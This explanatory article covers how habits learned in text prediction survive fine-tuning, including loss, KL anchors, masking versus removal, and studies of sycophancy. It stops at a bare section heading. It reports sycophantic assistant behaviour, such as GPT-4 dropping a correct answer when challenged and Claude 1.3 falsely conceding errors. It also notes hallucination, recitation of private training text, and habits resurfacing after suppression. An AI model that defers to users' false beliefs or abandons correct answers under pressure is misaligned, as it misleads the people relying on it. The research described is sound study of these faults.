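# Habits that language models learn in pretraining and keep after fine-tuning

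## Why predicting text rewards habits an assistant should not have

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in two stages. In pretraining, which is by far the larger stage, developers train the network to predict text piece by piece, using a very large collection of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum threads. In post-training, they train it to answer questions and follow instructions.

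Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language, but it also leaves habits that cause problems when the model is later used as an assistant. People who write on the web agree with each other's mistakes, repeat popular errors and continue in the style a page began in, so a model that predicts their writing well has to predict these behaviors too.

### Tokens and loss

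A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens for the smallest model and 250,624 for the other five. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

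Pretraining compares the network's predicted probabilities with the token that came next. If the network gave that token probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a batch of text.

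Statisticians call this kind of loss a strictly proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true frequencies. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) concludes that high probability "means typical, not correct", since no term in the objective refers to the world.

### A worked example

Suppose a writer states a false belief, and 70% of the continuations in the training text endorse it while 30% correct it. (The 70% is an assumption; the real rate would have to be measured.) A model that predicts endorsement with probability q has an expected loss of −[0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)].

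| Predicted probability of endorsement | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

Suppose people in the training text endorse a certain error 70% of the time and correct it the other 30%. A model that corrects the error 90% of the time, as a developer would like, has an average loss 1.03 nats higher than a model that matches people's rates. If q is the model's probability of endorsing the error, a training step on average raises the logit for endorsement in proportion to 0.7 − q. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward endorsement when q is 10%, and the push falls to zero as q reaches 70%.

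Training on prediction rewards a model for agreeing as often as people do, so a model that always agreed would predict badly. But software that always takes the most probable continuation, a setting called greedy decoding, turns a 70% tendency to agree into agreement every time.

Suppose half of these exchanges come from a fan forum where 90% of replies endorse the belief, and half from a debate page where 50% do. The overall rate is still 70%, but a model that can tell the two pages apart lowers its expected loss to 0.51. Training therefore rewards picking up cues about the writer's community, and the model learns to agree more where agreement is common.

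In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) changed the training objective but kept the text the same. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens. One model used the ordinary loss. For another, they put a marker before each sentence to show whether an automatic classifier had scored it as acceptable or offensive, and after training they prompted the model with the "acceptable" marker. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the marked one, although both had learned to predict offensive sentences. At least for toxicity and at this small scale, most of the difference comes from imitating text with nothing to separate the wanted from the unwanted.

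### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text where an assistant would reply to it. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may produce two more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Verma (2026) gives this example in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning in practice. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows actual output from the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Prompted to list three causes of World War I, the model produced text laid out like a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps.

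Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The objective hardly changes from pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the training stages of one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, whose SFT stage uses cross-entropy again but counts it only on the assistant's tokens. SFT is therefore still text prediction, on a corpus whose writers behave like good assistants. In the worked example, SFT replaces the 70% with a much lower figure, provided the developer's examples include people who state false beliefs.

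Preference training uses pairs of answers, each labeled with which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods train the model to produce preferred answers, whether or not anyone on the web would have written them.

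Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a program. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, the program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Developers often add a KL anchor, a penalty that keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using one distribution to predict another's output, and the 1.03 nats in the worked example is such a divergence.

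In *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning selected among patterns that the pretraining text had supplied. The researchers pretrained models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with three sets of worked solutions, each in its own recognisable format. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Within one pass over the training problems, a model with 150 million parameters was writing almost exclusively in one of the three formats. With a KL anchor ten times as strong, some answers in another format survived. The winning format was usually the most accurate one, but in one run the model settled on the format that had been less accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell.

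Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts that family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining figure. The K2 Team used a larger share for its biggest model, with 330 billion tokens of SFT after 15.1 trillion of pretraining, or about 2%. It also reversed the usual order, with reinforcement learning first and SFT last.

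The term "base model" now covers models that have had more than ordinary pretraining. Between pretraining and post-training, developers add mid-training, which keeps the prediction objective but uses more carefully chosen text. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and step-by-step reasoning in that text. The K2 Team added records of software agents at work, in chat format. About 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text were also synthetic. A base model from 2026 has therefore already trained on a good deal of assistant-like writing, and not everything it does comes from the way people write.

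Even so, training a model to assist can make it measurably worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions predicted worse on all nine, including collections of assistant dialogue, and further training on the same collections did not close the gap. The worked example would lead us to expect this of a model that stops imitating the average writer. But the result does not prove that bad habits have gone, because a model can also become worse at prediction when its output becomes more uniform, and Li and colleagues found considerable uniformity in the RLHF versions' output.

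### Three tests for a pretraining-rewarded habit

A pretraining-rewarded habit is a behaviour that the base model shows, that lowers loss on held-out text (ordinary text outside the training set), and that conflicts with what an assistant is for. The text must be held out because a network can lower its loss on training pages just by storing them.

A habit can fail any one of the tests while passing the other two. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is actually 152,643. This error passes two of the tests, because a base model made it and an assistant should not. It fails the loss test, because a better predictor would get the product right.

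The same work includes a case that fails only the base-model test. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, predicted seven years of bad luck. The smallest, with 350 million, produced only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. If the superstition is the more common continuation in web text, as Lin and colleagues suppose, the loss rewards it in both models, but the small one had not learned the text well enough to repeat it. Repeating the superstition would be a fault in an assistant of any size.

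Correct spelling fails only the test of conflict. It lowers loss and base models do it, and nobody wants it trained away.

The base-model test also has a practical weakness. If a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during pretraining, lacks a habit, that is weak evidence that pretraining does not teach it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints from different points in pretraining a few sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model can continue the pattern and answer 4, or do the subtraction and answer 8. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 answered correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed steady throughout pretraining.

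The result of the loss test depends on what the behaviour is compared with. Take a birthday that the training text never mentions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 nats when the date turns up. A model that puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 8.2, because text that begins "her birthday is" nearly always continues with a date. Prediction therefore rewards naming some date, though it favours no particular wrong one. The wrong date itself comes from incomplete learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove more generally, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that even when the training text contains no errors, a base model that fits it well should still produce some. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

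### Two neighbours

Faults of imperfect fitting, like the failed multiplication, look much the same to a user as rewarded habits, like the one in the mirror example. Lin and colleagues argued that a larger model, which predicts its training text better, should make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second. Some faults are hard to classify this way, such as the endless loops that base models fall into, which at least partly reflect imperfect fitting.

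Other faults come from post-training. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Web text alone would not explain that rate, and OpenAI traced the mentions to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the company's audit, in which the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them in 76.2% of datasets. The habit then spread to settings where the reward had never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company tried to curb the habit with an instruction in its coding tool's prompt.

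Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy better before reinforcement learning than after. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, the most common ten-word sequence in the RLHF models' answers to a prompt appeared in 60% of them. The base models' answers did not show this repetition.

A habit can come from both pretraining and preference training. If human raters prefer validation to correction, as the University of New Mexico page warns, preference training will reward agreement that the model had already learned from predicting text. The three tests do not require pretraining to be the only source of a habit. When both stages contribute, one has to measure the base model and the assistant separately to learn how much came from each.

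### When the same behaviour is a skill

The third test is hard to apply to the habit of continuing a document in its own style. Korbak and colleagues note that a model prompted with low-quality code is likely to produce more low-quality code, even when the user wants good code. But a novelist who asks for the next page of a chapter wants the model to match the existing style, and so does a programmer whose project has unusual conventions. Even within one file, a user may want a new function to match the existing indentation but not the existing bugs. The loss doesn't distinguish between them, because matching either one makes the text easier to predict.

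Continuing a pattern from the context is right in one of the tasks that Wen and colleagues set and wrong in another. In the first, the examples in the prompt label a great movie "negative" and a terrible film "positive", and a model succeeds by following them even though they contradict what it learned about those words. In the second, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3, and a model fails by following that sequence. Whether the behaviour is right depends on the task the person had in mind, so the test of conflict applies only to a behaviour in a particular setting.

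### The habits in question

Researchers have studied several candidate habits, and in each case making the habit rarer is not the same as removing it. The worked example shows a model agreeing with the user, endorsing an opinion because the person has just stated it. A model may also continue errors already in the context, so that one wrong step or bad line of code makes the next more probable. It may repeat itself, from overusing a phrase to getting stuck in an endless loop. When a popular belief is false, it may say what is likely instead of what is true. It may recite training text word for word, including private details or copyrighted work. It can also reproduce the social stereotypes and common errors of judgment in human writing. Because so much text consists of people and invented characters speaking, a model can slip into acting like one of them, including villains and fictional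 machines.

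## What it means to suppress, mask or remove a habit

Suppose a base model endorses users' false beliefs 70% of the time, and the assistant trained from it does so 5% of the time. The habit has been suppressed, a term that describes only the model's output. Post-training may have destroyed the mechanism that produced the habit, or it may have left the mechanism in place and reduced its influence on the answer. In the second case the habit is masked, and it can affect answers again when conditions change. A habit is removed only if the model no longer represents it and would have to learn it again. Resurfacing is the return of a suppressed habit because the context has changed or someone has trained the model further.

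A model can give bad answers 5% of the time whether later training masked a habit or removed it. To tell the two apart, researchers have mostly used small models and artificial text, where they know exactly what pretraining taught and what later training stopped rewarding.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2024) trained small language models to count letters in strings. In pretraining, a model learned to count the letter "a", among other things. Fine-tuning then trained it to count "b" on strings with exactly one more "b" than "a", so it could get every answer right by counting "a" and adding one. After fine-tuning, the model was much less accurate at reporting the count of "a".

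Jain and colleagues then deleted the neurons whose removal most helped the old task, counting the letter a. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate (with small adjustments at each step), accuracy at counting a's rose again after only 5 to 15 deletions, while accuracy at counting b's dropped. They called the deleted part a wrapper, meaning a small, local change to a model that still had the old capability. The change was small partly because the learning rate was only a hundredth of the rate used in pretraining. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, some models did lose information about the old count.

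They also tested models trained on simple short stories, which are closer to ordinary language. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, along with a control model pretrained on stories without twists. At the start of this retraining, one of the fine-tuned models and the control each wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% and the control in 31%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories. The loss is better evidence. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

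### Three questions about what is left inside

A model that counts again after a few deletions must have kept the capability, but this doesn't show how much the undamaged model still relied on it. To distinguish keeping information from using it, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* whether information that post-training no longer rewards is still represented, whether the decision still uses it, and how much of the variation in the network's activations (the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers) it accounts for.

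Their artificial text comes from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unseen states, and at each step emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the current state. To predict the next symbol well, a network has to infer the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief state. Small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn to represent it.

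In the main experiment, the hidden state has two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. At certain points the network chooses a symbol, and the reward depends only on whether that symbol is in the class that matches the task variable. Each class contains two symbols, and which one the base model prefers depends on what it has inferred about the nuisance variable. This preference stands in for a habit because the model learned it in pretraining and it doesn't affect the reward.

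To answer the first question, Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple linear model that tries to read the nuisance belief from the activations. For the second, they built pairs of histories that agree on everything about the task variable and differ only in the nuisance symbols. If swapping one history for the other changes the network's choice, the choice depends on the nuisance belief. The third is a measurement of variance. They report every answer relative to the base model, so 1 means no change, and the answers define three fates:

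- Information is erased if a probe can no longer recover it.
- It is rerouted if a probe can recover it but the decision no longer depends on it.
- It is rescaled if it is both recoverable and used, but takes up less of the variance.

For an assistant, the information might be what the user believes, and the habit might be repeating that belief in its answers. After rerouting, the belief would still be readable inside the model, but the answer would no longer follow it, which is close to what masking means. Rescaling would leave the habit fully active. Erasing the information would create another problem, because an assistant needs it to correct a user's mistaken belief.

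The results below split the nuisance belief into a visible part, which affects the next symbol, and an invisible part, which affects only later symbols. β is the strength of the KL anchor.

| Post-training | Visible part decodable | Invisible part decodable | Use in the decision | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
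| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| SFT, ten times as long, strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

SFT rerouted the decision around the nuisance belief without erasing the belief. When the examples always named the same symbol for a class, the visible part of the belief stayed 0.98 as decodable as before, while the belief's effect on the decision fell to 0.15. The network still used the information elsewhere, and its ordinary next-symbol predictions kept 0.56 of their original response to it. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 reached nearly the same reward (0.691 against 0.693) but left the effect on the decision at 1.00. The two methods differ in how they choose among equally good answers. SFT follows the choices of the person who wrote the examples, which here ignored the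 nuisance variable, while anchored reinforcement learning follows the model's own earlier preferences.

To erase the invisible part, Li, Zheng and colleagues had to train for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000 and add strong weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step unless the training objective counteracts it. Under SFT, the invisible part's decodability then fell to 0.69 of its original value after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. The visible part, which next-symbol prediction had used, was still at 0.90.

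The last column of the table is easy to misread as showing that information was lost. In a trained network, Li, Zheng and colleagues shrank the nuisance signal to a tenth of its size and enlarged the next layer's response to compensate. The signal's share of variance fell at least twentyfold, but the probe's accuracy and the network's behaviour did not change. So finding that a fine-tuned model's activations are "compressed" is not enough to show that anything has been removed. The team saw the same pattern in three pairs of released base and post-trained Qwen models. After post-training, the later layers' activations spread over 12 to 19% fewer effective dimensions, but a probe could recover the belief state about as well as before.

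### What a KL anchor preserves

For reinforcement learning with a KL anchor, a short calculation gives the odds of a habit in advance. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, π(y) the trained model's, and R(y) the reward. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Raising π(y) slightly changes this total at the rate R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1). At the best distribution the rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving some probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would raise the total. So ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] equals R(y)/β plus a constant, which means

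π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows that the new odds between them are the old odds times exp(difference in reward / β). If the two answers earn the same reward, this multiplier is 1, so a model that preferred one of them 3:1 before training still prefers it 3:1 afterwards, at any β above zero.

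Now take a habit that the base model favours 9:1 over the alternative, and a reward that is one unit lower for the habit.

| β | Odds of habit to alternative | Habit's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.3 : 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 : 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 1 : 2,447 | 0.04% |
| 0.04 | 1 : 8 billion | practically none |

With a strong anchor, the habit can remain the more common answer even though every instance of it lowers the reward. It almost vanishes when the anchor is weak, though the multiplier never reaches zero. The formula describes only the model's output, so it can't show whether the network has lost the habit or only stopped expressing it. It also applies to each prompt separately, so it gives no guarantee for prompts unlike those in training.

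If the reward doesn't depend on a habit, then by this calculation training doesn't change how common the habit is among answers with the same reward. Suppose the reward checks only the final number in a mathematics answer, and the base model opens three out of four of its correct answers by complimenting the question. After training, three out of four correct answers will still open that way. But the habit may become more common overall. If the base model was wrong 60% of the time and never complimented the question in its wrong answers, compliments rise from 30% of all answers to 75% once the wrong answers are gone.

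The formula describes the optimum, which actual training may not reach. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that it predicted the results well in small transformers: at β of 0.04 or more, the log-odds between equally rewarded symbols ended at 0.93 to 1.02 times the base model's. They then trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on a similar task written as a stream of letters in the prompt. With β of 0.3 or more, the original preferences returned within 1,000 steps. With β at 0.04, the log-odds first overshot by a factor of six to nine. In the one run they continued, the log-odds took more than 4,000 steps to return. Stopping such a run early would have left the model with a stronger preference between equally rewarded symbols than it started with.

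*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and treats β = 1 as a stress test. According to Li, Zheng and colleagues, most current recipes have dropped the anchor. Without it, the preservation argument no longer applies, and as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out, any distribution that puts all its probability on the best-rewarded answers maximises the objective. If several answers tie, the reward does not determine how the probability is divided among them.

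Without an anchor, what happens to the ties depends on the details of training. In the small transformers, each class collapsed onto a single symbol whatever the history, and in only five of nine cases that symbol was the one the base model had preferred on average. In the Qwen3 models, the existing preferences grew to ten to twenty times their original log-odds. At ten times the log-odds, a 3:1 preference becomes 59,049:1. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also finds that training without an anchor collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Dropping the anchor therefore frees the model from its pretrained habits in principle, but in practice it can entrench the ones that the reward ignores.

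A very weak anchor (a small β) may not help much. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small β pushes training toward a narrow set of high-scoring answers. In their small transformers, Li, Zheng and colleagues found that the switch occurred at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. Because the anchor copies the starting model's odds, it preserves variety only where that model already had it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak anchor and equal rewards, even the optimal distribution tends to be concentrated.

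Strong anchors can also hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model with a strong anchor (β = 0.3). On one planning task, the model kept roughly its original diversity of solutions and still solved the problems well. On another task, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct was 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed earlier successes instead of anchoring.

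### Two timescales of forgetting

SFT has no anchor, so experiments are needed to determine how long a habit's internal basis lasts during it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the output and the internal representation over the same training runs in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*.

Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. A top symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. In the smallest version, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much as six different sentences can express one meaning. For fine-tuning, they deleted three of the six and continued ordinary next-token training on what remained. The deleted expansions never appeared in the fine-tuning data, just as sycophantic replies would never appear in a carefully written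 set of example answers, but nothing penalized them.

The share of deleted expansions in the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero at every level of the grammar. To see what the network retained internally, Luo and colleagues replaced one permitted expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal states just before the last token. For a long time the states hardly differed, so the network was still treating the two forms as equivalent. It could also still predict the right ending after a context full of deleted forms. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training than it took to suppress the deleted forms in the output.

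The two losses respond differently to the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps the size of each parameter's step close to the learning rate. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a parameter moves a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, so covering the same distance at a tenth of the learning rate takes ten times as many steps. If the steps point at random, most of the movement cancels and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it takes a hundred times as many. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the loss in the output followed the first pattern and the loss in the internal representation followed the second.

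So fine-tuning suppresses the behaviour directly, while the representation decays because small random movements of the parameters add up. Luo and colleagues support this with two further experiments. In the first, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down a token's probability once the token was very improbable. The behaviour levelled off at a low rate, and the representation decayed on the same schedule as before. In the second, they added a pull toward the pretrained parameters. The behaviour was suppressed as quickly as before, but with a strong enough pull the representation lasted the whole run. Suppression is easier than removal mainly because it requires very little movement of the parameters.

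This also limits the finding that erasure needs weight decay. Luo and colleagues' models lost the representations without weight decay, but they were trained for up to 10 million steps, 200 times as long as the longest run by Li, Zheng and colleagues. With weight decay, Luo and colleagues' models also lost the representations sooner.

In a test on natural language, a model with 34 million parameters was pretrained on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100, but the model started to lose its internal distinction between a coherent French sentence and the same words shuffled only after about step 100. The same happened with English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French. In two larger code models fine-tuned on particular formatting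 conventions, this delay between the change in output and the internal change appeared only in some cases.

Luo and colleagues suggest that language models whose suppressed abilities can be recovered are between the two stages. That is plausible, but the bilingual experiment leaves less room for it than the grammar experiment does. One hundred steps in the bilingual experiment are about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of what the model saw in pretraining, and the post-training of some current models is a larger fraction of their pretraining than that. However, fine-tuning on English alone doesn't require a model to keep any French, whereas an assistant's training text still contains people who flatter, repeat themselves and make mistakes. The assistant has to recognise these habits in a user's message even if it never shows them itself.

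### Telling masking from removal

The simplest test is to run the same prompts through the base model and the checkpoint from each later stage, which shows whether a habit became rarer and at which stage. It reveals little about how the model's internals changed. In the grammar experiment, the output looked much the same after a hundred thousand steps as after several million, though the representation was intact at the earlier point and failing by the later one.

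A probe examines a model's internal representations directly, but it can succeed on information the model doesn't use and miss information stored in another form. In experiments by Li, Zheng and colleagues, anchored training rotated the nuisance representation by 20 to 77 degrees, so a probe fitted to the base model failed on the trained one, while a newly fitted probe worked. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found a subtler case in a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. After they trained it to stop outputting one of the features, a linear probe for that feature scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a more flexible probe scored 0.72.

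Changing the context gives the most direct evidence of masking. If new wording brings a habit back while the parameters stay the same, whatever produces the habit must have survived, as with assistants that recite their training text under an unusual prompt. This inference holds only if the prompt doesn't contain so many examples of the habit that the model could be copying them. Failing to bring the habit back is much weaker evidence that it is gone. When Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted forms, the models almost always continued with permitted ones, although the deleted forms were still well represented in the models. Much later in training, deleted forms did become more common at the top level of the grammar, but this was a side effect of removal. The models could no longer interpret the first half properly, and some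 of their arbitrary continuations happened to match a deleted rule.

Retraining tests measure how quickly a habit returns when the training text contains it again. The speed is only meaningful when compared with that of a model that never had the habit, which is why the control in the plot-twist experiment matters. A slow return doesn't show whether the habit was removed or suppressed. *DETER* (2026) describes models that learned during pretraining to suppress medical text. One such model, with about a billion parameters, needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to reach normal performance on medical text as a model whose training data had left medicine out. In the grammar experiment, the lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than a new network needed to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression.

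When an intervention seems to bring back a suppressed habit, it helps to check that the habit returns selectively, in response to the right inputs. Samanta and colleagues restored a single parameter of their tiny network to its earlier value, and the network's score for detecting the suppressed feature rose from 0.51 to 0.82. Another intervention also made the silent output respond, but more strongly when the feature was absent, and the score fell to 0.16. Similarly, a prompt that makes an assistant agree with false statements has revived sycophancy only if the agreement depends on what the user believes, since an assistant that agrees with everything may just be confused.

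### The objection that a trace is not a disposition

Much of the evidence for masking is information decoded from a model, which need not show that the model is still inclined to act on a habit. A doctor can describe quack remedies in detail with no inclination to prescribe them, and an assistant that recognises flattery has to represent it somehow. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found clusters of words unsuitable for print in the output weights of a small Qwen model, both before and after instruction tuning. Miyashita read them from the stored weights without running the model, so they are not evidence that the assistant is inclined to say them.

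The objection is correct about probes. Li, Zheng and colleagues found information that one of their networks had almost entirely stopped using. The network was recurrent, meaning that it carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next. After SFT, more than half of the invisible part could still be decoded from that summary, but its influence on the network's later predictions had fallen to about 1% of its earlier level.

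Such a trace may also be hard to use again. When they froze their trained transformers and fitted a new output layer to a task that needed the nuisance variable, the layer learned the task from the base model's activations within 154 to 244 steps. After SFT, 2,000 steps were not enough, although a probe could still find the information. A habit in this condition fits neither definition well. It has not been removed, because the model still represents part of what the habit relied on, but calling it masked would require showing that it can act again.

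The objection is weaker against experiments that bring the behaviour back, such as the neuron deletions by Jain and colleagues. These show more than a trace of the behaviour, because the old computation runs again after a small change. For habits in real assistants, then, reviving the habit with a changed context or a small intervention is strong evidence of masking, while a probe alone is weak evidence.

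These results come from toy models, which limits how far they apply to assistants. In the experiments of Li, Zheng and colleagues, the model makes a single choice that does not feed back into the text, whereas an assistant writes hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes context for the next. The reward also does not depend on their stand-in for a habit, while developers usually train against sycophancy or repetition on purpose. Finally, a grammar's rules can be listed and deleted, but nobody has such a list for flattery, which probably draws on much of what a model has learned about people, so it is harder to say what removing it would mean.

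## Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is an assistant's habit of telling users what they already think. The term covers two behaviours. In the first, the model defers to a claim in the prompt. For example, if the user writes "I think the answer is B" before the question, the model becomes more likely to answer B. In the second, the model answers correctly but drops its answer when the user objects.

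Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tended to accept users' wrong suggestions and to abandon correct answers when challenged. Suggesting a wrong answer could lower accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user admitted to being unsure. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged in this way.

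Text prediction plausibly rewards deferring to a user's stated beliefs, for the reason given in the earlier worked example of a stated false belief. There is less reason to think it rewards backing down when challenged, because people who are told they are wrong sometimes concede but often argue back.

### An early dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used invented user biographies to test whether models defer to users. In each one, a user introduces themselves, describes their views, and asks the model to choose between two answers to a contested question in politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignores the biography should side with the user about half the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) reports that Perez's team found that large pretrained models already agreed with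 the user, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

The blogger nostalgebraist got a different result with OpenAI's base models. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), the model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%. Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is", as a reader suggested, changed the figures only slightly, to 56.7% and 52.6%.

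Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on Google's PaLM models and found that agreement did grow with size. It rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, raised agreement at every size, by 26.0% for the smallest model. Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason why size should matter, but suggested that larger models may be better at identifying which answer fits the user's views.

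The test is part of the problem, because its prompt shows that an assistant speaks next but not what kind of assistant. A base model has to guess from the rest of the text, and text that opens with one political outlook often continues with it. How strongly a good predictor should favor the user's views therefore depends on its training text, which differed between the companies.

Sharma and colleagues examined whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. They described 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features and fitted a model to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. They also tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning. Some forms of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic at the start, so they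 concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

### Gap, push and flip

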